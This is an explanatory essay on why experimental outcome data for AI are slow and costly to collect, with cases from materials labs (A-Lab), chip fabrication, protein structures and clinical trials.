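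Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, the main disagreement is about disorder. The calculations put each element in its own place in the crystal, but in a real sample two elements may share the same places at random. Leeman and colleagues regard this disordered form as a different material from the predicted one. They concluded that about two thirds of the claimed compounds were probably known disordered materials, and that most of the rest had already appeared in the literature.

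In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reduced the count of successes to 36 compounds out of 57 targets. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They then checked the other 40 claimed successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected count still includes partly disordered versions of targets, so it doesn't settle the dispute with Leeman and colleagues.

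*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that the record supports A-Lab's ability to carry out syntheses automatically, but that the correction limits the claims about novelty. The labels are the larger concern for anyone training a model on such results. If the software records a known, disordered material as a success, the next model will be trained as if the original prediction were right. A-Lab's robots made the samples in 17 days, but its builders took more than two years to publish a corrected account of what the samples were.

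### What automation speeds up and what it leaves

Robots can work through the night and handle far more samples than people can. Rainbow, a system of four robotic modules, carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Ginkgo's chief executive describes the appeal as starting an experiment in the evening and waking up to data. Software can also schedule instruments so that robots prepare one batch while another incubates.

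Automation raises throughput much more than it shortens the delay. Suppose a test takes 12 hours of handling and 20 hours of incubation, and robots cut the handling to one hour. The result arrives after 21 hours instead of 32. If the sample must instead spend a week in a furnace, the same robots cut the delay from 180 hours to 169, or by about 6%. In a two-year ageing test, the saving would be negligible. Automation can even lengthen the wait, since plates in Ginkgo's laboratory sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the instruments were busy.

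Some of the handling also remains manual. In *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the New York company Radical AI says it can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day. But its tests of how far a sample stretches before breaking are only partly automated. Its chief executive considers processing and manufacturing the largest bottleneck in materials science, because the know-how takes so long to acquire. New automated laboratories also take time to build. The US Department of Energy is paying for one with 97 robots that should open by 2030.

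*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that automated synthesis has not greatly changed the overall rate of materials discovery, even though predictions now outnumber syntheses by orders of magnitude. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the backlog to move to laboratory experiments as hypotheses become easier to generate, unless there is major investment in equipment.

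### Why published results are a poor substitute

Scientific papers already contain millions of experimental results, and a model can read them at almost no cost. However, researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that worked, which is called publication bias. Suppose chemists try two recipes 1,000 times each, and the first works 30% of the time and the second 60%. If they publish every success but only one failure in ten, the literature will show success rates of 81% and 94%. A model trained on it would overestimate both success rates and greatly underestimate the difference between them.

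Laboratory notebooks can supply some of the missing data on failed experiments. Ding cites a study of crystal growth in hot water, in which a model trained on old records, including failures, recommended conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. This shows that a model can learn from such records. Measuring how much the failures contributed would require a comparison with the same model trained only on successes.

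Papers also leave out details that affect the result. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (Qi, 2026) lists failed attempts, intermediate decisions and practical tricks among what papers usually omit. A short methods section could easily leave out Ginkgo's changes to its stock solutions, yet without them the assay was less than half as precise. For some inorganic syntheses, researchers may not even know which factors are critical.

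The same recipe can also give different results in different laboratories, or even in different containers. GPT-5's cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates. Another of its mixtures produced slightly less in tubes (2.77) but much more in the plates (0.78), though its repeats varied widely. If one laboratory published results from tubes and another from plates, a model given the results without the container types could rank the mixtures wrongly.

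Corrections don't reach every later paper either. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of automated laboratories, gives A-Lab's original figure of 41 new compounds. Databases can also fail to flag compounds that are already known. This happened with three of the compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, and the researchers found the earlier reports only after a more thorough search of the literature.

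### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive in which scientists record published measurements consistently. It opened in 1971 and now holds more than 200,000 experimentally determined structures, mostly of proteins. Determining a structure can take months or years. The RCSB, the American organisation that helps run the archive, has estimated that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing the whole archive would cost more than $20 billion.

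DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, on these structures and large databases of sequences. The training process compared the predicted positions of the atoms with the measured ones and adjusted the model to reduce the difference. DeepMind didn't have to wait for new experiments, because structural biologists had spent nearly 50 years producing the structures for their own purposes.

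Protein structure suited this approach unusually well. The archive uses a standard format, and experts check and curate the entries. A protein's sequence also contains nearly all the information AlphaFold needs, and most proteins fold into much the same shape in any competent laboratory. The lack of failed experiments in the archive did little harm, because AlphaFold had to predict a protein's shape, not whether an attempt to measure it would succeed.

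Predictions are weaker where the archive has gaps. The flexible loops that antibodies use to grip their targets are underrepresented in the training data and hard to predict. Many antibody sequences in other databases have no record of what they bind or how strongly. Ding also points to BindCraft, a program for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. Its developers used AlphaFold 3 to screen designs, and a substantial share of the designs that passed the screen failed in the laboratory.

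New assays can fill some gaps in the data faster than structural biologists filled the Protein Data Bank. Tsuboyama and colleagues measured how stably proteins fold, using one method under consistent conditions, and obtained about 776,000 usable results. Their assay tests many proteins at once and measures their stability quickly, but finding out whether a protein works as a medicine takes much longer.

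## Collecting results from manufacturing runs

Factories measure their products constantly, but most of these measurements come from running the same process in the same way, so engineers can learn little from them about what a different setting would do. To find out, a factory usually has to make a trial run, which uses up materials and takes machine time away from products it could sell. Some defects appear only at the final test or after years of use. Testing how many charges a battery survives can take so long that researchers try to predict the number from the battery's early charges.

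### How long a chip takes to make

A chip factory builds hundreds of chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It adds, patterns and etches one layer after another, using plates called masks to set the patterns. An older article, Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling fab cycle times*, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives typical layer counts for several generations of chip. Multiplying the two gives a rough time in the factory:

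| Chip generation | Mask layers | Days in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | 40–50 | 40–75 |
| 14 and 10 nanometres | 60 | 60–90 |
| 7 nanometres | 80–85 | 80–128 |
| 5 nanometres | 100 | 100–150 |

*Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical cycle time of 120 days for the newer 2-nanometre generation. Rapidus, a Japanese company that plans to start mass production in 2027, promises 50 days, and 15 for urgent orders. An engineer who has to see finished chips before choosing her next change would get three rounds a year at 120 days, seven at 50 and 24 at 15.

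Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting, according to the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. An urgent wafer can finish much sooner by going to the front of every queue, but other wafers then wait longer. Faster machines haven't shortened the total time in the factory. Robert Leachman, a professor of industrial engineering at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that chip complexity had grown faster than tool productivity.

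The delay also makes mistakes expensive. A factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and takes 120 days to finish each one has 120,000 wafers in progress. If a fault in one of the first steps shows up only at the final test, nearly all of those wafers could have the fault.

Engineers therefore avoid waiting for finished chips when they can. To develop an etching step, they put a test wafer through that step alone, cut it open and measure the etched shape under an electron microscope. The shape is a proxy for yield, the share of chips that work. Once a new recipe (a combination of machine settings) produces the right shape, the factory sends wafers through the remaining steps and measures the yield. Changing the circuit pattern costs more because it requires at least one new mask.

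Even the quick check costs more than $1,000 per experiment for the wafer and the use of the machine and microscope, according to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023). Engineers typically test only about a hundred recipes out of potentially trillions.

### A contest between engineers and algorithms

Kanarik's team, all at the equipment maker Lam Research, turned this search into a game. Each player had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide by choosing 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows. A simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, including its width at the top, and all six had to fall within set ranges. Players could submit one recipe at a time or several in a batch, and the score was the total spent before a recipe succeeded:

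cost to target = $1,000 × (recipes tested + batches run)

About one random recipe in 33,000 met the target, so a player who guessed would expect to spend more than $33 million to find one.

Six engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They usually changed one or two settings at a time and submitted about four recipes per batch. The senior engineers spent roughly half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. All the engineers improved quickly at first and then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The best senior engineer finished after spending $105,000.

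The algorithms were three versions of Bayesian optimisation, the method described above for choosing laboratory experiments. Each made 100 attempts with no prior knowledge of etching, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. To save computing time, the researchers stopped most attempts when their cost reached $105,000. They let one continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

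The researchers then let the best engineer start and handed her or his results to an algorithm, along with a narrower range for each setting. With an early handover, the algorithms did much better but still lost more often than they won:

| Algorithm | Attempts that beat the engineer, starting alone | With an early handover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 43% |
| 3 | 11% | 42% |

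A somewhat later handover worked best, with the third algorithm reaching the target at a median cost of $52,000, including the engineer's spending. Waiting even longer raised the cost, because the algorithm chose better experiments than the engineer did in the final stage. Kanarik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to identify the best handover point in advance.

The researchers think the algorithms failed because they wasted experiments searching a huge space that an engineer could mostly rule out. The numbers support this, since a random recipe was 90 times more likely to succeed within the engineer's narrower ranges. They estimate that pure guessing within those ranges would have beaten the $105,000 mark 13% of the time, more often than any of the algorithms did alone.

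The rules also put the algorithms at a disadvantage. An engineer running four recipes per batch paid $1,250 per recipe. The algorithms began with 32 random recipes and then ran one at a time, at $2,000 each. Even if the first 32 counted as a single batch, they cost $33,000, which left enough for only 36 more within the engineer's total. Recipes would have cost less each if an algorithm had proposed several at once, but it would have had fewer results to guide each choice. The contest also took place in a simulator, partly because real wafers and machines vary too much for a clean comparison, and an algorithm in a factory would have to handle that variation.

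### What later work has found

The 2023 contest used algorithms that knew no chemistry, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do for a factory now. The best later evidence comes from a real machine, a laser that cuts finished wafers into separate chips. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) describes using an algorithm to tune this process, which also had 11 settings. Some of the researchers work for ASMPT, which makes the machine. The algorithm first relied on quick inspections for cracks and chipped edges, and only later on strength tests, which destroy about 20 chips for each combination of settings.

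The search on production wafers took about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer usually takes two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the algorithm saved neither time nor material. It required less expertise, because a technician could run the whole search. The researchers had also spent three weeks on plain silicon wafers beforehand, and used what the model learned there to set up the search on production wafers.

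| Settings | Wafers per hour | Met the requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard starting recipe | 3.70 | No, half of the cuts had chipped edges |
| Starting recipe, adjusted by an engineer | 3.01 | Yes |
| Best recipe that the algorithm tried | 2.81 | Yes |
| Recipe that its final model predicted to be best | 3.25 | Yes |
| Predicted recipe, adjusted by an engineer | 4.03 | Yes |

Here the algorithm went first and the engineer finished, the reverse of the order that won in 2023. One likely reason is that trials were cheaper. The machine could fit dozens of trial cuts on one wafer, so the algorithm could run 174 iterations and fail many times. The comparison is limited because Leeftink and colleagues checked each recipe on only one wafer and didn't give an engineer a second three-week search without the algorithm's help. The model's predictions also weren't always safe. When speed had priority,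 it proposed a different recipe, which cracked the corners of 16% of the chips.

Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), including a Lam Research employee, report in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* that their method found an etching recipe in five iterations, against at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer. (The 84 appears to be the number of recipes the best engineer tried in the 2023 game, since 84 recipes in 21 batches would cost exactly $105,000.) But the five iterations exclude the data used to train an emulator, a model that imitates the machine, and both the data and the machine were simulated. The method also uses the slope of the machine's response to each setting, which a simulator can supply but a real etching machine can't. Estimating the slopes by changing each of the 11 settings in turn would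 take 11 extra runs per iteration, or about 60 runs in all.

Language models might be able to do the engineer's part of the work, since they are trained on the textbooks. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested this on atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film in very thin layers. Agents based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had to find how long to expose a surface to each of two chemicals. They used about 5 to 26 samples on average, depending on the process and the starting guess, and by their own assessment succeeded in nearly every run. But on one slow process, GPT-5 agents that started from very short exposures stopped at settings that gave, on average, only 86% of the film growth they should have reached. The reactor was a simple simulation with two settings, so the result doesn't show whether a language model could narrow down 11 settings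 as the engineer did.

### Joining the records

A factory that has run for years has already paid for many results, and a model that could learn from them would need fewer trials. But Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and engineering expertise in the fab* notes that clean data on each new combination of layers is scarce, a shortage that people in the industry call "the little data problem". The older data are often fragmented.

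To train a model to predict yield, a developer has to link the settings of every machine that processed a wafer to test results that arrive months later. Each machine may store its logs separately, and the team that runs one machine may be unable to see the next machine's logs. Other records exist only on paper or as scans of handwritten forms. The records may also identify the same wafer differently. One machine might record it as "lot 4471, slot 12", while the test equipment uses a serial number. If somebody moved the wafer to another slot along the way, the developer could attach the test result to the wrong wafer without noticing.

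Cleaning the data also requires knowledge that isn't in the files. If two columns are identical, they may be copies of one sensor's readings, and the developer can delete one. Or they may come from two sensors whose readings happened to match because a certain setting was off that day. Someone who knows the machine has to determine which explanation is correct.

Getting permission can take longer than the technical work. Chip makers worry about industrial espionage, and some keep their factory networks separate from the internet. A software company that has signed a large contract may still have to persuade each department to hand over its data. Staff may be busy, or fear that the analysis will make them look bad or replace them. The work grows with the number of data sources and largely starts again at the next company, which is one argument for buying a factory. Language models can now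 write much of the code for cleaning data, and many manufacturers have begun to centralise their data for their own purposes. The technical work should therefore get faster, but negotiations will probably speed up less.

### What production logs leave out

Even if a developer has joined all the records, a model trained on them could still give bad advice, because the records don't come from experiments.

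One problem is that settings rarely change. When a model estimates how strongly a setting affects a result, the uncertainty in its estimate is roughly:

standard error ≈ σ ÷ (*s*√*n*)

Here σ is the noise in the results, *s* is how much the setting varies and *n* is the number of records. If a trial varies a temperature by 5 degrees and normal production varies it by only half a degree, the production log needs 100 times as many records as the trial to give an equally precise estimate.

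When settings do change, it is often because something has gone wrong. Suppose that residue builds up in an etching chamber and causes defects, and that operators respond by raising the power. The true defect rates might be:

| Chamber | Power | Defective chips | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Normal | 2% | Yes |
| Dirty | Normal | 10% | No |
| Dirty | Raised | 6% | Yes |

In the log, the defect rate is 2% at normal power and 6% at raised power. A model trained on this log would predict that raising the power triples the defect rate, and would recommend normal power. Following this advice in a dirty chamber would increase the defect rate from 6% to 10%. If the operators' correction were perfect, the defect rate would be 2% at both settings, and the model would predict that power makes no difference.

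Recording how dirty the chamber was would show that the comparison is unfair. But the data still wouldn't include any runs in a dirty chamber without raised power, because the operators always raised the power when the chamber was dirty.

Old logs can also describe conditions that no longer hold. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) warns that past data reflect a particular calibration, source of ingredients and chamber history, and that a model that starts from them may do worse on a new task than one that starts without them. It recommends comparing the two. The review covers research laboratories, but factory machines also age and get recalibrated.

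### Small planned variations

Factories can address this problem by deliberately changing settings during normal production. The statistician George Box proposed a version of this in 1957, called evolutionary operation, in which a factory makes changes small enough that its products remain fit to sell. Assigning the changes at random keeps them from depending on the faults that would otherwise prompt them.

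In the dirty-chamber example, operators could raise the power for a random half of the wafers and leave it at normal for the rest. By the formula used earlier for drug trials, distinguishing a 10% defect rate from a 6% one takes about 720 chips at each setting. The chips made at normal power would include about 29 more defective ones than if they had been made at the higher power, which is a small loss for learning that the usual response works. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because chips on the same wafer go through the chamber together and tend to fail together.

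Smaller adjustments take more chips to test. Detecting that a new setting raises the defect rate from 2% to 2.2% takes about 81,000 chips per setting, and the trial produces about 160 additional defective chips. A more cautious change with half the effect takes about 315,000 chips per setting and produces about 315 additional defective chips. Halving the effect therefore roughly quadruples the number of chips needed and doubles the number of additional defects, although it lowers the risk to any single wafer. Varying several settings independently in one factorial trial allows the same chips to be used to test each setting.

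Results arrive only when the wafers are tested. If a factory with a 120-day production cycle changes an early step, and only the final yield can show whether the change helped, it has to wait about four months to find out. Customers can also object to the change. A carmaker that has approved chips from one process may not accept chips from a slightly different one.

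## Collecting results from patients

Because a new drug can harm patients, a drug company has to test it on a few people before testing it on many, and satisfy ethics committees and regulators along the way. These trials produce some of the most reliable outcome data that exist, but the data are also among the slowest and most expensive to collect. Hospitals also hold millions of records of ordinary treatment, which cost less to use but are much harder to interpret.

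### The stages of a drug trial

Companies normally test a drug in three phases:

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | A few people, usually healthy volunteers | A small group of patients | A larger group of patients |
| Main question | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Does it seem to work? | Does it work well enough to approve? |
| Duration in a standard planning model | 18 months | 30 months | 30 months |
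| Average measured duration | 33 months | 38 months | 45 months |
| Drugs that succeed | 40–65% | 29–40% | About 58% |

The descriptions follow *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*. The durations come from *Sources & Evidence*, a compilation of published figures by the newsletter Deep Phenotype. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives the range of Phase I success rates and the lower Phase II rate. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the higher Phase II rate, and Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives the Phase III average.

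If half of all drugs pass Phase I, 40% of those pass Phase II and 58% of those pass Phase III, about 12% pass all three. A company has to start with nearly nine drugs for each success. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* puts the average cost of developing a new drug at $704 million, with estimates from $318 million to $2.8 billion. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that about three quarters of development costs go to drugs that fail.

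The phases can overlap, so their average durations don't add up to the total. Clinical development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), written by an executive at the trial company IQVIA.

Each trial also has its own stages:

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
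| Approval | An ethics committee, and often a regulator, reviews the plan | Varies by country |
| Site set-up | Hospitals agree terms, train staff and open for enrolment | About 17 months until every site is open |
| Recruitment | Hospitals find patients who qualify and agree to take part | 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024 |
| Follow-up | Patients take the drug and staff record what happens | Weeks to many years |
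| Analysis | Staff correct the data, lock the database and compare the groups | About 37 days from the last visit to a locked database |

Recruitment often goes badly. Deep Phenotype cites a review of 114 British trials, of which only 31% reached their original target.

### Which delays reform could shorten

Biology determines how long a drug takes to help or harm someone. Most of the remaining delay in collecting results comes from rules and organisation, and reform can shorten only that part.

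The HEALEY trial, which tests several drugs for the nerve disease ALS within one shared structure, shows how large the organisational part can be. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses the trial's records to estimate that adding a drug takes 37 months and costs $21.2 million for 160 participants, although the main follow-up lasts only six months. This is still much faster than running Phase II and Phase III trials separately, which typically takes 6.7 years, because HEALEY combines the two phases. The cost is about $132,500 per participant, which would pay for three million scored attempts in R1-Zero's training.

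Deep Phenotype estimates that, in a 108-month timeline from choosing a drug to selling it, 54 months go to treating and observing patients, 26 to running trials, 16 to regulatory review and 12 to earlier laboratory and animal work. It assumes that AI could remove 40–60% of the time spent running trials, 10–25% of the time spent on the early work and none of the rest. This would shorten the timeline by 11–17%.

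The estimate is rough. The 26 months are what remains after subtracting the other three numbers, and they include all 18 months of Phase I, although volunteers are taking the drug for part of that time. But the 54 months include much of the recruitment for Phases II and III, which better organisation could speed up. The timeline also leaves out the gaps between trials. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. Biology could account for well under half of the delay for a drug that acts within months, and well over half for one that prevents a disease.

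Approval rules also differ between countries. In the United States, a company needs permission from an ethics board and must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a Phase I trial. For most early trials in Australia, an ethics committee approves the plan and the company only notifies the regulator. Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and more numerous, reports from informal interviews with industry leaders that Australian sites can start treating patients about twice as fast. Hospitals can still cause delays. *The Australian clinical trial landscape* reports that people who run trials in Australian health services complained of unnecessary layers of governance and slow departmental approvals.

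More money can sometimes shorten the follow-up too. Trials of drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, can't end until enough patients have had fractures. With twice as many patients, the same number of fractures would occur in about half the time. But these trials already enrol 10,000–16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, according to Teslo. A shorter trial would also miss any benefits or harms that take years to appear.

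Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that trials will take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that he is confusing the chance that a drug works with the time it takes to find out. She is mostly right, but a better drug can need a smaller trial. By the formula used earlier, a trial of a drug that cuts the yearly rate of strokes and heart attacks from 10% to 5% needs about 430 patients per group, compared with 3,200 for a cut to 8%. If recruiting for the larger trial took 16 months, the same hospitals could recruit enough patients for the smaller one in about two months, but they would still need to follow those patients for a year.

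### How AI-designed drugs have done

Few AI-designed drugs have completed trials. The best-known analysis, by the Boston Consulting Group, is Meier, Markey and van Langen's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* It looked at companies that had used AI from the start and covered about two dozen molecules, according to ProMarket, an economics publication. In Phase I, 80–90% of the molecules succeeded, compared with about half of drugs in general. In Phase II, about 40% succeeded, which is typical.

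BioSpace reports the same rates from the data company PitchBook but compares the 40% with an industry average of 29%, which makes the AI drugs look better than average. It also reports that AI-focused companies had completed only 10 trials. If these were the Phase II trials and four succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 12% to 74%. Ten trials are too few to show whether AI-designed drugs do better or worse than others in Phase II. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 29% one would take about 290 drugs in each group.

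The Phase I result is stronger. For example, 21 successes out of 24 would give an interval of about 68% to 97%. However, "success" in Phase I often means the company went on to Phase II, which is partly a business decision.

A newer analysis reduces this problem by comparing small companies that use AI with other small companies. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a Phase I success rate of 75% for AI-enabled drugs over the latest three years, substantially higher than the comparison group's. Phase II rates were about the same in both groups, and there were too few Phase III results to analyse. Roland calls the set of drugs relatively small but doesn't give the number. Industry-wide success rates did not change from the year before.

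Individual trials in 2025 had mixed results. IntuitionLabs, a software company, reports that Schrödinger, a company known for computational drug design, halted its drug SGR-2921 in August after two treatment-related deaths. IntuitionLabs also quotes the 2025 paper on rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for lung scarring. According to that paper, AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others, and none had yet passed Phase III.

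*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target in the body helps patients. So AI may be producing molecules that are safe and that the body absorbs and removes well, without being any better at identifying which targets matter.

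*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a less flattering explanation from Bender and colleagues, which is that most AI-derived drugs use established biology and chemistry, so they were already less likely to cause safety problems. Roland's data are consistent with this, because the largest share of the AI programmes designed a molecule for a target that was typically already known. But known targets should also improve the odds in Phase II, so an ordinary result there is somewhat disappointing.

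Before modern AI, drug companies similarly reduced the kinds of failure they could test for within days, but not the kind that took years to measure. Deep Phenotype reports that poor absorption and related problems caused about 40% of drug failures in 1991 but only about 10% by 2000, after companies introduced quick laboratory tests for them. Failures because the drug didn't help patients did not become rarer. In a later study of 640 drugs in late-stage trials, 54% failed, and 57% of those failures were for lack of efficacy.

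If AI raised the Phase I success rate from 50% to 85% and changed nothing else, a company would need to test about five drugs per success instead of nearly nine, but each success would still take more than four Phase II trials.

### How long follow-up affects investment

A good chance of success may not be enough to attract investment in a drug. Osteoporosis researchers have an unusually reliable rat model, and 83.7% of Phase III trials for the disease succeed. Yet Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drug candidates in late-stage development, and blames the size and length of the trials. Competition from older drugs might also explain the lack of interest, so this one disease can't establish that the trials are the cause.

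Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, tested the idea across cancer research. Their model starts with patents, which last 20 years and usually begin before the trials do. The longer the trials take, the fewer years of protected sales remain. The expected number of those years, discounted to the time of invention, is:

protected years = *p* × (*d*ᵗ − *d*²⁰) ÷ (1 − *d*)

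Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the number of years from invention to sale, and *d* is how much a year's sales are worth relative to the same sales a year earlier. With *d* = 0.9 and certain success, a drug that takes five years to reach the market has 4.7 protected years by this measure. One that takes 15 years has 0.8, a drop of 82%. The same delay reduces the drug's value to society by only 65%, because patients can keep using it after the patent ends. A company that discounts future years more heavily than society does has even less reason to develop the slower drug.

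To measure the effect, Budish and colleagues needed to know how long trials would take even for drugs that nobody had developed. They estimated this from patients' survival time, because developers usually have to show that a cancer drug prolongs life. A private company funded a trial in advanced prostate cancer that followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The US National Cancer Institute funded one in early prostate cancer that followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

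The economists matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. The number of trials fell as survival improved:

| Stage | Patients alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Metastatic (spread to distant organs) | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localised | About 70% | 6,083 |

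Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, those with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average, and the pattern held after adjusting for the number of patients.

Early cancers might simply be harder to improve on, or patients might want treatments for them less. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts blood and bone marrow measurements as a surrogate endpoint, an earlier signal used in place of survival. These blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates, and the number of trials didn't fall as survival improved. Among cancers that kill quickly, where an earlier signal saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the rest. This makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study. (Teslo describes the 112% as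 extra private investment, but the count includes publicly funded trials.)

Public funders also ran fewer trials when survival was longer, but the drop was larger for companies. For each ten-point rise in survival, public trials fell by 8.6% and private ones by about 13%. Essentially all trials longer than 20 years with a known sponsor had public funding.

Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the delay by one year would raise research investment by 7–23%, and that Americans diagnosed in 2003 lost 890,000 years of life because of the longer delays for other cancers. They value those years at $89 billion, though the confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion. The study counts trials rather than dollars, and about half of the trials lacked sponsor information. Still, both comparisons suggest that slow outcomes reduce the number of experiments as well as delaying their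 results. An AI developer who collected every cancer trial would have far more data on extending the last months of life than on prevention.

### What health records leave out

A hospital can avoid the cost of a trial by looking up what happened to past patients. It has already paid for their treatment, and some of the outcomes are years old. But doctors tend to give stronger treatments to sicker patients, so a good drug can look harmful, as raising the power did in the etching log. Suppose drug B cuts the rate of strokes by a fifth, and doctors mostly reserve it for severe cases (the figures are invented):

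| Patients | Drug A: strokes / patients | Drug B: strokes / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 40 / 800 (5%) | 8 / 200 (4%) |
| Severe cases | 30 / 200 (15%) | 96 / 800 (12%) |
| All | 70 / 1,000 (7%) | 104 / 1,000 (10.4%) |

The totals favour drug A. Unlike the etching log, these records include both treatments for both mild and severe cases, so comparing the drugs within each group solves the problem. This works only if the records show how ill each patient was, and a doctor may have chosen drug B because the patient looked frail, without writing that down.

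Hospital records also miss events treated elsewhere. Someone who has a stroke while travelling may go to another hospital, and the first hospital's records won't include the stroke. If the hospital misses 30% of events on both drugs, true rates of 10% and 8% appear as 7% and 5.6%. Detecting the difference would then take about 4,700 patients per group instead of 3,200. If patients on one drug are more likely to go elsewhere, the comparison will be biased in that drug's favour, and adding more records won't correct the bias.

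For some conditions, doctors learn the outcome only if they order a test. This creates the problem of selective labels, where a decision determines which outcomes are recorded. Suppose 100 patients have records that look identical. A doctor tests the 40 who seem most unwell and finds a blocked artery in 20 of them. Of the 60 she sends home, six also have a blockage. The true rate is 26%, but a model trained on the test results would estimate 50%. The hospital couldn't detect this error from its test results, because it has none for the other 60 patients.

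### Which patients should have a heart-attack test

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist, and Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and health researcher, dealt with this problem in a study of emergency departments. *Health Data Platforms* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2024) summarises the work. Chest pain can come from a heart attack or from something as harmless as acid reflux. To be certain, doctors have to pass a tube into the heart's arteries and look for blockages, sometimes after a cheaper stress test. The researchers trained a model on records from a large hospital to predict who would turn out to have a blockage.

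The researchers could compare the model's prediction with the test result only for patients whom doctors had tested. The average test cost $89,714 per year of life gained, which is good value by American standards, but testing the patients the model ranked lowest cost $1,352,466 per year gained. At a limit of $150,000 per year of life, the model's predictions implied that doctors should cut 62% of the tests.

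It was harder to show that doctors were testing too few high-risk patients. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, only 38.3% had a test. The doctors might have been right to leave out the rest, for reasons that weren't in the records. The researchers used two other kinds of evidence:

- They looked for serious heart problems in the 30 days after the visit, which could appear in the records whether or not a patient had been tested. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% of untested patients had one, enough under clinical guidelines to justify a test.
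- They compared shifts, because some emergency shifts test more patients than others. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were less likely to die, by 2.5 percentage points or 32%. More testing made no significant difference to patients on average.

The shift comparison works like a small experiment if the shifts differ only in the amount of testing. If the shifts with more testing also had better doctors, some of the benefit might be due to the doctors. Only the highest-risk patients benefited, which makes this less likely, though very ill patients might also gain the most from a better doctor.

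The work also took more than eight years, partly because of restrictions on who could use the data, although the researchers blame themselves for some of the delay. They had to define what counted as a missed heart attack in the data and write software to recover heart tracings that the hospital had stored as images. They conclude that access to data is the main obstacle to medical AI. Both researchers hold large stakes in Dandelion Health, a company that provides such access.

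### Measuring more in each early trial

If trials remain slow and expensive, researchers could try to learn more from each one. Teslo argues for this in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, using the example of CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells from a patient's blood, engineer them to recognise cancer and put them back.

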